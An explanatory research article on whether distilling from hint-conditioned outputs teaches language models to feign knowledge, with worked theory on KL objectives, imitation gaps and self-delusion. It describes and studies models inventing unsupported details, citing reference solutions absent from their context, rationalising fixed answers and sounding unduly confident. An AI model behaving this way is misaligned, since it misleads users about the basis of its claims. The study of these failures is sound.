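# Does training on hint-conditioned outputs teach models to feign knowledge they lack?

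## The training methods in question and four ways of feigning knowledge

Developers often train a language model on text whose writer could see information that the model won't have in use. For example, a developer might give a model a competition problem it cannot solve, along with a worked solution, and ask for a derivation. The model writes a fluent one that ends in the right number. The developer then removes the solution and trains the same model to produce that derivation from the problem alone. This may make the model better at mathematics, but it may also make it better at writing steps that look like a derivation but that only someone who already knew the answer would have had a reason to write.

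A hint is extra material that the writer can see while producing an output. Research papers usually call it privileged information or privileged context, and it need not be a solution. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists system prompts, source documents and written-out skills among the hints in current use. Hint-conditioned output is text that a model or person produces with the hint in view and that a developer then uses as a training target without the hint. The practice has grown fast, and Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred works on a single variant. The worry is that it teaches models to feign knowledge, meaning they write as if they had a basis for a statement when they have none.

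### Learning by imitation

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To train it, developers take existing text, check at each position how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjust the model's weights to raise that probability. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. For a prompt x and a response y, it minimises

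−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model finds each token of the response likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

This formula does not depend on how the writer arrived at y. If the writer also had a hint h, the response came from the distribution p(y | x, h), but training still increases its probability given x alone. Two identical derivations have the same effect on the weights, even if one writer worked out the answer and the other copied it from a solution sheet.

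Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Traditionally the teacher is a larger network. In the methods below, the two usually start as the same network, and the teacher's only advantage is a hint in its prompt. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) divides such methods by which model writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it with the hint in its prompt, and the student learns to reproduce it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it without the hint, and training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's.

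### Context distillation

The oldest of the three procedures began as a way to avoid needing a long prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got a raw language model to behave like an assistant by placing a 4,600-word prompt before every conversation. The prompt contained fourteen invented dialogues in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. But it used up part of the limited text the model could take in, and it required extra computation and memory every time.

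Their remedy was to train the prompt's effect into the weights. They took ordinary text X from a large corpus, computed the original model's predictions for X with the prompt C in front, and trained a copy to make the same predictions without C. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Fine-tuning on the fourteen dialogues would have had a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas fine-tuning on the list only teaches a model that such lists are common. The distilled model behaved much like the prompted one, although human raters preferred the prompted version in about 53% of comparisons.

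Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. A developer supplies task inputs, a long prompt template for the teacher and a short one for the student. The teacher receives each input with full instructions and examples, then writes out its working and an answer. A simple program removes the working, and the student is trained to give the answer from the short prompt. Snell and colleagues compare this to typing a friend's phone number, which takes conscious recall at first but not after enough repetition. In one experiment, the student needed about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher at inference.

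### Rationalization in STaR

*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), uses a training loop to teach a model step-by-step reasoning from questions that come with answers but no explanations.

1. The model attempts every question, writing a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) and then an answer.
2. A filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt and the model writes a new rationale. The filter keeps it if it reaches that answer.
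4. The developer deletes the hint and stores the question with its new rationale, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
5. The original model trains on both sets of rationales, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout. Without this step the loop stalls, because the model gets no training target from a question it never answers correctly.

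Rationalization helped on some tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, a six-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% with it and 68.8% without it. On grade-school word problems the difference was small, 10.7% against 10.1%. The method's weak point is its filter, which checks only the final answer. A model that has the answer in its prompt can pass that check with almost any rationale, including one that doesn't support the answer.

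### On-policy self-distillation

In STaR, the model copies whole texts that a better-informed version of itself wrote. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a method in which the student writes instead. The paper's example problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2.

1. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
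2. The teacher, which is the same network with its starting weights, receives the problem, a reference solution ("First find f′(x) = 6x + 2, then evaluate at x = 2", giving 14) and a request to solve the problem using its own approach. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. The teacher stays fixed.

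In a made-up example, the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +" and gives "2" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 20%, while the teacher gives "2" 98%. The update raises the student's probability for "2" and lowers it for "3", which is good instruction. But the same rule applies to every word, mathematical or not. After "according to the", the teacher will probably give "reference" a higher probability than the student does, because the teacher's prompt contains the phrase "reference solution", and the update raises that too. Zhao and colleagues found that the gaps between teacher and student were largest on a small set of stylistic tokens, not on mathematical ones, and they cap how much any single token can contribute to the update.

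Developers like the method because it corrects every token, even in a failed attempt, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics gives one reward for an attempt of hundreds or thousands of tokens. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 64.8% on three mathematics competitions at the best checkpoint, against 64.0% for reinforcement learning and 61.8% before training. Their method needed one short attempt per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Although self-distillation generates fewer tokens, each step can take longer. Robert and Qader cite a measurement of 20.6 seconds per step, against 11.2 seconds for reinforcement learning, and attribute the method's advantage to needing fewer steps.

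*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation of how a model can learn from itself, which is that it can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can produce one, and a hint improves its judgment further. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the advantage comes from the hint. Starting from a 1.7-billion-parameter student's failed attempts, a teacher with the correct solution recovered the right answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. The teacher's rate fell to 37% with an empty hint and 32% with an unrelated solution.

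The hint can also replace reasoning that a developer cannot obtain, since some companies hide their models' reasoning and show only the actions. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, simulate this situation with DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, an open model whose reasoning they could read. They train smaller models to use software tools, using only its recorded actions. They turn those actions into hints that range from complete commands with their arguments to only the tools' names, or into a summary that the small model writes for itself.

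### Four behaviours to look for

An *unsupported specific* is a definite detail, such as a name, number, date or finding, that neither the input nor the model's knowledge supports. For example, a developer might train a model on biographies whose writers had the subject's personnel file open. Asked later about an obscure town councillor, the model writes that she was born in Leeds on 14 May 1961. It has learned that biographies give a place and date of birth, so it supplies them without knowing them. Zelikman and colleagues found a similar but smaller problem in their own model's outputs. Asked what might happen to a bottle after a person's hand hurts from hitting it, the model states in its rationale, without justification, that the bottle is broken. They do not trace such cases to the hints, so the example does not show what causes the behaviour.

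A model makes a *reference to an absent source* when it cites a document, solution, image or tool result that is not in its context. For example, a user might paste one clause of a contract, and the model might reply that the clause is valid "as Schedule 3 confirms", though the conversation contains no Schedule 3. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained with on-policy self-distillation wrote "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", though its prompt contained no reference solution. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) records the phrase "the given solution" from student models that saw only the question. This is the easiest of the four behaviours to detect, because anyone can check what the prompt contained.

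*Rationalised reasoning* consists of steps written to justify an answer already fixed, presented as if they had produced it. A model asked how many primes lie below 100 might list a dozen, say that the rest follow the same pattern, and conclude that there are 25. The answer is right and every listed number is prime, but the model did not get the total from the list. One STaR rationale, about a singer whose foot catches on a wire, starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble and concludes that the answer is "stumble". That circularity is easy to spot, but a skilful rationalisation can be true line by line. Detecting it then takes other evidence, such as what the model does on problems where nobody supplied the answer.

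*Unearned confidence* is stated or implied certainty above the model's actual rate of being right. A model that identifies old books and writes "this is certainly the 1887 edition" has unearned confidence if such statements are correct only six times in ten. No single answer can reveal this, since a model that is rightly 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten. One reason to expect unearned confidence from training on hint-conditioned outputs is that Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that text written with the solution in view contains far fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps".

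The behaviours often occur together. A model that writes "the earlier scan showed a 6 mm nodule" about a patient with no earlier scan on file is giving an unsupported detail and citing an absent source, and its confident tone may well be unwarranted too.

### Lying, error and real learning

"Feigning" here describes text and implies no intent. A liar believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead. A model that writes "as Schedule 3 confirms" may have no representation of the schedule's absence and may only be continuing the text in the way its training made likely. Askell and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model might present "an honest-seeming facade in imitation of its training data", for example by implying that it could book a flight. The model could not do this, although the assistant in the imitated text perhaps could. Whether some models also deceive deliberately is a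 separate question that needs different evidence.

Plain error also differs from feigning. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 step by step, makes a carrying mistake and writes 398 has shown real working, and a reader can find the mistake. Feigning concerns the basis of a statement, so the statement itself can be true. If the councillor really was born in Leeds, the model guessed correctly but still presented a guess as a fact. The rationales in Zelikman and colleagues' list of reasoning failures all accompany answers they count as correct.

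The most important distinction for judging these methods is between feigned knowledge and real learning, because hints are supposed to teach the student something it retains without them. Snell and colleagues gave a teacher full task instructions and a student only the raw inputs. The student's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7 after distillation, compared with the teacher's 43.4. That student is not feigning knowledge when it acts as though it had read the instructions, because their content is now in its weights. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* names two useful measures. *Conditional utility* is how much a hint helps while it is present, and *question-only transfer* is how well the student does once it is gone. A large gain in conditional utility with little gain in question-only transfer is a warning sign, because the student has practised the wording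 of informed answers without acquiring the knowledge behind them.

### Three kinds of hint

How much a student can really learn depends on what sort of hint its teacher had.

The student can work out some hints from the input. For example, differentiating 3x² + 2x − 5 gives 14 at x = 2, so the reference solution adds nothing that the problem does not already determine. A target written with such a hint may still teach the student poorly, but the student can in principle get from the question to the answer.

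Other hints recur, so the student can memorise them. The standard example is a system prompt that precedes every conversation. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, built a purer example by inventing a battery cell with two physical rules that appear nowhere else. No model could guess the rules, but the same rule sheet underlies every training question, so training can store it in the weights.

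The troublesome hints are those the student can neither infer from the input nor memorise. Examples are a patient's earlier scan, or a letter that only the writer of the target had read. Such hints differ from case to case, so memorising a thousand old scans does not help the student predict the next patient's. *PAST* (2026) contains a small mathematical example. The task is to write a string of T binary digits that are all the same. An untrained student in effect tosses a fair coin for each digit and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or once in 512 tries for ten digits. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and writes that digit everywhere, so it always succeeds. The student cannot see that digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position it must predict. The closest it can come to matching the teacher is to keep tossing a fair coin, so it learns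 nothing from the training.

Real hints mix information the student could derive from the question with information it could not. Yang and colleagues treat even a reference solution as something the student cannot derive, because a problem usually has many valid solutions and the student cannot tell from the question which one the teacher saw. That seems right for the solution's wording and choice of method, but wrong for its final answer. Whether a hint is derivable also depends on the student. An olympiad proof follows from the problem statement, but a small model that cannot find the proof is in practice no better placed than if it were missing the patient's scan. This applies to STaR, whose rationalization step selects exactly the questions the model has just failed.

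### What a fair comparison requires

Models invented details and overstated their certainty before anyone trained them on hint-conditioned outputs, so finding feigned knowledge after such training does not show that the hint caused it. Testing this requires two student models trained with the same problems, filter and procedure, differing only in whether the writer of their training text had the hint.

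Most published comparisons change more than that. STaR with rationalization also trains on harder questions that the version without rationalization never includes, so the gain from 68.8% to 72.5% reflects the added questions as well as the hints. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of self-distillation with fine-tuning on written solutions changes both who wrote the text and the form of the feedback.

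Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to the ideal in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, with what they call a one-bit experiment. One model writes reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contains only the problem, while the answer-conditioned prompt adds the correct answer and asks for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues keep only reasoning that ends correctly in both cases, match the examples, and train two copies of the model in the same way. The copy trained on answer-conditioned reasoning solved fewer problems afterwards. The usual correctness filter cannot prevent this, because the answer-conditioned reasoning that passes it also reaches the right answer.

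The answer-conditioned prompt both reveals the answer and tells the model to aim for it, and the resulting reasoning is shorter. To separate these differences, Lee and colleagues ran further versions, one set with the answer visible but different instructions, and one with the answer-blind reasoning cut to the same length. Xu gives both writers the same instruction and rule sheet and adds a worked solution for only one, but the targets still differ in length. Robert and Qader also ask for a control with an empty or random hint, which would separate the effect of the hint's content from that of a longer or stranger prompt.

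A test of feigning also has to check the students' outputs for these behaviours and compare their rates, preferably including some questions where the honest response is that the input does not determine the answer. Most of these experiments report accuracy, but a student can lose accuracy without inventing anything, for instance by running out of tokens before it reaches an answer, and it can gain accuracy while citing solutions it never saw.

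## What theory predicts when the teacher knows something the student cannot

Before on-policy self-distillation existed, researchers had argued that imitating a better-informed writer should make a model invent things. Their argument concerned human demonstrators, whose knowledge plays the role of the hint. It applies equally to a teacher model with a document in its prompt. In that case the prediction can be exact, because the loss function determines what the best possible student would do.

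### The behaviour-cloning argument

Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations of a task. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers is one form of it.

1. The loss depends only on how probable the student finds the demonstrator's words, given what the student can see.
2. What demonstrators write depends on what they know. Someone who knows an answer states it, and someone who doesn't will look it up, ask, or admit it.
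3. The student knows different things from the demonstrator, and whoever assembles the training data can't tell which answers the student already has.
4. When a training answer lies outside the student's knowledge, the student can lower its loss in two ways. It can memorise that answer, or it can learn to produce an answer of the right type whenever it meets a question of that type.
5. Memorising one answer does nothing for the next question, but the habit of answering carries over.

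The student therefore learns to answer whether or not it knows.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. As The Decoder reported, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, which it learns to read from during fine-tuning. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for it teaches the model to report what it knows. If the graph lacks "Solo", training the model to name the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to supply a title regardless. Both training answers are correct, so checking the data for errors would not reveal the problem.

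Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote the argument out at length and limited it to factual questions, because answering them depends on what the model knows, while summarising a supplied text or inventing a story does not. Removing a hint turns a harmless request into a risky one, because the teacher can read the answer in a document but the student has to recall it or guess. Goldberg also applied the argument to training open models on ChatGPT's outputs, which was then a new practice. The open model knows a different set of facts, so it would learn to make things up where ChatGPT knew more and to abstain where ChatGPT knew less.

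The argument also applies in reverse, when the demonstrator knows less than the model. If a demonstrator writes "I'm not sure" when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, a model that knows the answer is Ouagadougou learns to withhold it. It may also learn to look up things it could have stated directly. This wastes effort and hides what the model can do, but it is usually less dangerous than making things up. The same model can be overconfident on subjects where its demonstrators were experts and too cautious where they were novices. Demonstrators and models can also differ in skill. People who multiply well in their heads rarely use a calculator, and a weaker model that copies them will use one too rarely.

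OpenAI listed the problem among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, noting that supervised training misleads a model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows". Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. Demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, but the model has to be scored on its own answers to learn when. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

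Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights may add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT study, in which models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the original model and models that went on to reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The original model is not a neutral baseline, though, because it too learned by imitating writers who knew things it did not. Later experiments fine-tuned models on facts they did not know, to examine how much a student memorises and how much it picks up the habit of feigning knowledge.

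### A worked example with four cities

Memorising does not help the student when the hint differs from one question to the next. Suppose users ask in which city various small French firms signed their leases. The teacher has each firm's lease in its prompt and always states the city. The student sees only the question, and given that alone, the lease names Lyon with probability 0.4, Nantes with 0.3, Lille with 0.2 and Metz with 0.1.

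Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, the loss of supervised fine-tuning. If q(c) is the share of leases that name city c, and the student gives that city probability p(c), the average loss in bits is

−Σ q(c) log₂ p(c).

This sum is smallest when p equals q, so the student that minimizes it names Lyon 40% of the time, Nantes 30%, Lille 20% and Metz 10%. It is right when its draw matches the lease, which has probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. A student that always said Lyon would be right 40% of the time, so perfect imitation makes the student less accurate than its own information allows.

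The lowest loss a student can reach on new questions is about 1.85 bits, the entropy of the four chances. A student that reaches it almost never abstains, because the teacher never writes "I don't know" and any probability the student gives to those words is taken from the cities. A student that abstained half the time, and otherwise named the cities in the same proportions, would have a loss exactly one bit higher. Training therefore removes abstention even from a student that abstained at the start.

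This student's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since it gives Lyon a probability of 0.4 and Lyon is correct 40% of the time. But its wording conveys unearned confidence, because "the firm signed its lease in Lyon" reads the same whether the writer had the lease or drew the city at random. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves more generally that a student that cannot see the hint does best by matching the average of the teacher's distributions over all the hints compatible with what it can see, and that this average is at least as spread out as the individual distributions are on average. The theory therefore predicts a student whose token probabilities are less certain than the teacher's but whose sentences are just as assertive.

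### Reversing the divergence

Minimising cross-entropy against a fixed teacher amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to what the teacher would write. Some self-distillation methods use the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for writing what the teacher finds improbable. The best student is then a different one. *AVSD* (2026), which proposes a method for combining teachers that see different hints, includes the derivation. Averaged over hints h, the loss for a student p against teachers q_h is

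Σ p(v) log p(v) − Σ p(v) E_h[log q_h(v)],

where the sums run over the possible outputs v. The minimum is at p(v) ∝ exp(E_h[log q_h(v)]), the normalised geometric mean of the teachers, whereas forward KL gives their ordinary arithmetic mean.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, the teacher's smallest probabilities now matter. Suppose the teacher sees the lease and gives every option other than the correct city, including "I don't know", a probability of 10⁻⁶. Lyon's log-probability is near zero in the 40% of cases where it is correct and log(10⁻⁶) in the other 60%, so its weight before normalising is (10⁻⁶)^0.6. Abstention's log-probability is always log(10⁻⁶), so its weight is 10⁻⁶. Dividing every weight by 10⁻⁶ gives about 251 for Lyon, 63 for Nantes, 16 for Lille, 4 for Metz and 1 for abstaining.

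| Output | Chance of being correct | Best student, cross-entropy | Best student, averaged reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Nantes | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Lille | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Metz | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| "I don't know" | – | practically 0% | 0.3% |

Under reverse KL, the student's probability for each option depends on how often the teacher rules that option out. The teacher rules out Lyon in 60% of cases, Metz in 90% and abstention in all of them. These frequencies enter as exponents, which magnifies modest differences, so Lyon's four-to-three lead over Nantes grows to four to one. The student is now right about 37% of the time, which is better than before, but it is also more misleading in one way. Someone who asks the same question twice gets the same city about 60% of the time, compared with 30% from the cross-entropy student, and may take the agreement as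 a sign that the student knows the answer.

The 0.3% abstention rate is small, but it is about three thousand times the teacher's. The student still abstains sometimes because the teacher also rules out each city in most cases. A less certain teacher would lead the student to abstain more often. For example, if the teacher gave each option other than its answer a probability of 1%, the best student would abstain about 7% of the time and name Lyon about 41% of the time.

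Actual training may stop well short of this optimum. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradients and finds that, under reverse KL, the gradient on a token scales with the probability the student already gives it. A student that starts out saying "I don't know" almost every time would therefore get almost no gradient toward naming the cities. Robert and Qader explain that under forward KL, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the two models' probabilities, which here is nearly as large as possible. The student could thus keep saying "I don't know" for much longer under reverse KL, even though it would almost never say so at the optimum.

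### Splitting the loss in two

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates what the student can learn from what it can't. For forward KL at each position in the text,

loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; hint | question, text so far).

The second term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the hint adds about the teacher's next token beyond the question and the text so far. This term does not depend on the student's weights, so training cannot reduce it. The proof inserts the average teacher into the logarithm and separates the two parts. In the lease example, the lease fully determines the teacher's choice of city, so the mutual information is the whole 1.85 bits.

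Yang and colleagues use this to explain a difference they observed in training. The divergence between teacher and student keeps falling when the teacher is a separate model that sees the same input as the student. When the teacher is the same model with a solution in its prompt, the divergence drops for a few steps and then stalls.

A floor on the loss does no damage by itself, because it doesn't depend on the weights and so adds nothing to the average gradient. Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to the individual updates. Each update uses particular hints, and its gradient is the sum of a useful part, which moves the student toward the average teacher, and a deviation specific to those hints. Once the student in the lease example has the right rates, a lease that names Lyon still raises the probability of Lyon and lowers that of the other cities, and a lease that names Metz does the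 same for Metz. These changes cancel over all leases. On their account, the useful part dominates early in training and then fades, but the deviations stay the same size. As the deviations accumulate, they cause the weights to encode links between particular questions and particular hints, which Yang and colleagues call the origin of leakage. Their formula for the size of the deviations is approximate because it omits the interactions between tokens, as their appendix acknowledges.

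The trouble with this account is that all language-model training has such noise, yet ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make models cite reference solutions. Most passages could continue in several ways and the training text shows just one, so each example pushes the model away from the correct average, and the pushes cancel only over many examples. The noise account does fit memorisation. A student trained repeatedly on the same thousand problems can learn which solution belongs to which problem, and its training loss can then fall below the floor while its loss on new problems does not.

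The phrase "the reference solution says" may have a simpler origin, though this is an inference from the formula and not a result that Yang and colleagues report. Suppose that at a certain point the teacher gives this phrase a probability of 20%, whichever solution is in its prompt. The average teacher then also gives it 20%. Because this probability doesn't vary with the hint, the phrase adds nothing to the mutual information or the noise. It belongs entirely to the matching term, the part of the loss that Yang and colleagues treat as benign. An ideal student, with unlimited data and no noise, would write the phrase 20% of the time. Only the words after "says" depend on the hint, and the ideal student would draw those from the average teacher, just as it drew a city.

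The two explanations imply different remedies. Larger batches and smaller steps should reduce the phrase if noise causes it, but they will make little difference if the average teacher does, and developers will then have to change what the teacher writes. Yang and colleagues found that such references became steadily more frequent as training went on, which fits both explanations. Late in training with a fixed teacher, however, the frequency should level off at the teacher's own rate if the student is converging on the average teacher, but could keep rising past that rate if noise is accumulating. This test would be less clear if the teacher shared the student's changing weights, because each update to the student would also change the teacher.

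The same inference applies to *AVSD*'s method, which scores the student's text with three teachers, one that sees a full solution, one a partial solution and one only the final answer. The update follows the direction the teachers favour on average, and extra support from a single teacher can change its size but not reverse it. That should limit content that depends on one particular hint. It does not protect against a phrase that all three teachers favour, and all three see some hint.

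### The imitation gap

Robotics researchers reached the averaging result some years earlier. They often train a robot to copy an expert program that can see the whole simulated world, even though the robot will have only its own sensors. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the ideal imitator's policy at any observation is the average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. They call the resulting difference between expert and imitator the imitation gap.

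Their main example shows a harm that the four cities example does not. An agent faces several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which is the same in every episode. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2, and the rest each give a penalty of 2. The good door changes at random. An agent that doesn't know which door is good should learn the code and take the safe reward of 1. The expert knows, so it always goes straight to the good door. With four doors, an agent that imitates the expert picks at random among the three without a code, losing two-thirds of a point on average, and it never sees the code entered.

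For a language model, the coded door corresponds to abstaining, asking a question or running a search. A teacher with the document in its prompt doesn't need any of these, so its outputs contain no examples of them. Weihs and colleagues make a similar point about searching. In their example, an agent is in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, and the sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and never turns back, so its imitator steps left or right at random until it can see an end.

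The door example also shows a difficulty with Schulman's remedy. After imitation, reinforcement learning would first have to undo the student's habit of opening the uncoded doors. The student would then have to find the full code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Goldberg concedes a similar difficulty with language models. If a model never produces "I don't know", reward cannot reinforce that answer, so the model may first need some supervised examples of abstaining. Weihs and colleagues instead train an auxiliary copy of the expert on the student's observations alone, to find where the student can imitate the expert. The student imitates where the copy reproduces the expert closely and learns mainly from reward elsewhere.

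### Self-generated text as false evidence

So far the student has made a single guess. In a longer answer, the model builds on what it has already written, which creates a further problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained to predict the expert learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made that choice. The paper calls this self-delusion.

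Feedback doesn't always stop an imitator from mistaking its own actions for evidence of what the expert knows. In another simulation, one of five slot machines pays out more often than the others, and the expert knows which one and plays it 60% of the time. In one run, the imitator played the third machine in nineteen of twenty rounds, although it paid only five times and the first machine was the best. The imitator treated each play as further evidence that an expert preferred the third machine. Of three such runs, one settled on the best machine and two mostly played wrong ones.

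The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about the hidden cause, and to update only on their results. With that change, all three runs ended on the best machine. The same applies to language, where the actions are words. A student trained on teacher-written answers about leases has seen "Lyon" only in text whose writer had read a lease that named Lyon. When the student writes "Lyon" on a 40% guess, it continues as if the lease had named Lyon, and may add a landlord and a street that fit the guess but are also unsupported.

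Letting the student write the text during training addresses this in part. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model choose its own action and that the expert then reveal what it would have done at that point. They show that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, because they contain no expert response to the model's own mistakes. On-policy self-distillation has the same structure. If the student writes "Lyon", the lease in the teacher's prompt names a different city 60% of the time, and in those cases the teacher will tend to favour a correction. The student can learn from this that its own statement was weak evidence. But the correction may well be "wait, the lease says Nantes". That would explain the form of the leaked sentence that Yang and colleagues recorded, in which a student broke off its calculation because it contradicted a reference solution the student did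 not have.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows when on-policy training is enough for a student to match an expert who knows a hidden fact. A student trained only on the expert's records treats its own past actions as evidence about that fact, as if the expert had chosen them, and so settles on an answer too soon. On-policy training removes this error. The paper proves that the student's average performance then approaches the expert's over a long episode, provided that its observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and that it can recover from early mistakes. In a five-choice experiment, the on-policy student matched the expert wherever feedback carried any information. Under many settings, the student trained only on records repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps and succeeded only in the one episode in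 five where that choice was right.

A model that searches, runs code or talks with a user who corrects it may meet those conditions, but a model that only answers one factual question does not, because it receives nothing that could reveal the hidden fact. Even the corrected imitator of Ortega and colleagues begins by sampling a guess about what is hidden, then acts as an expert would if the guess were true. This is a good way to explore slot machines, since the payouts soon reveal a bad guess, but when the model gives a single answer, the user receives the guess before anything can correct it.

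### When theory predicts no harm

If the student can infer the hint from its input, the mutual information is zero and the averaging is harmless. Only one hint is compatible with the question, so the average teacher and the actual teacher are the same. Robert and Qader take a similar criterion from robotics, that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. They cite a driving system in which one program learns with the exact layout of the scene and a second, which has only a camera, learns to imitate the first. This works because the layout can be recovered from the image. The mathematical result depends, however, on the student being able to carry out the inference, which a small model faced with an olympiad proof often cannot do.

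A hint that never changes, such as a fixed system prompt, is also safe on this measure, because there is nothing to average over. Ortega and colleagues add that self-delusion becomes negligible when the rest of the input gives enough information about the hidden cause, because the model's own words then barely change its estimate of that cause. For a language model, this might mean a question so detailed that only one answer fits.

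The remaining case is a hint that has no effect on the teacher's text. A teacher that has seen the lease but writes only what someone without it could have written would be harmless to copy, and it would say "I don't know" when asked for the city. Zero mutual information doesn't guarantee this, because the text can be independent of which hint the teacher has and still depend on whether it has one. A teacher that always works under the same system prompt may write "as my instructions require", and its student will then cite instructions that are not in its context, even if it follows them perfectly. To rule that out, the teacher's text has to match what the same model would write without a hint, and then the student learns nothing from the hint.

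## Teacher forcing: the correct prefix as a hint

Developers choose to supply hints such as documents, leases and worked solutions. Ordinary language-model training also supplies a hint by default, because the model sees all the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. If the training text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", the model predicts "inland" after reading "Canberra", even if it would have written "Sydney" itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is fast because the whole text already exists, so the model can process every position at once. In use, however, the model has only its own words to continue from.

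The correct prefix therefore acts as a hint that later disappears, and the model's own text takes its place. If the model writes "Canberra" unaided, it has the same context it had in training, whereas it can't reproduce a lease or a patient's earlier scan that it hasn't seen. The harm from teacher forcing thus depends on how often the model's own text is wrong and on what the model learned to do with the correct text during training.

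### Exposure bias

A model trained this way never practises continuing from "Sydney". Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once the model's text departs from the reference, its later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. A theorem in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the text's length. For example, if each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fresh mistake, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a 100-token text will contain about five bad tokens on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

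Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed an early remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Before each training prediction, their method randomly gives the model either the true previous token or the model's own guess at it. The model almost always gets the true token at first, then gets it less often as training goes on. On image captions, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Giving the model only its own guesses from the start cut the score to 11.2. Replacing the guesses with random words gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain came from noise alone.

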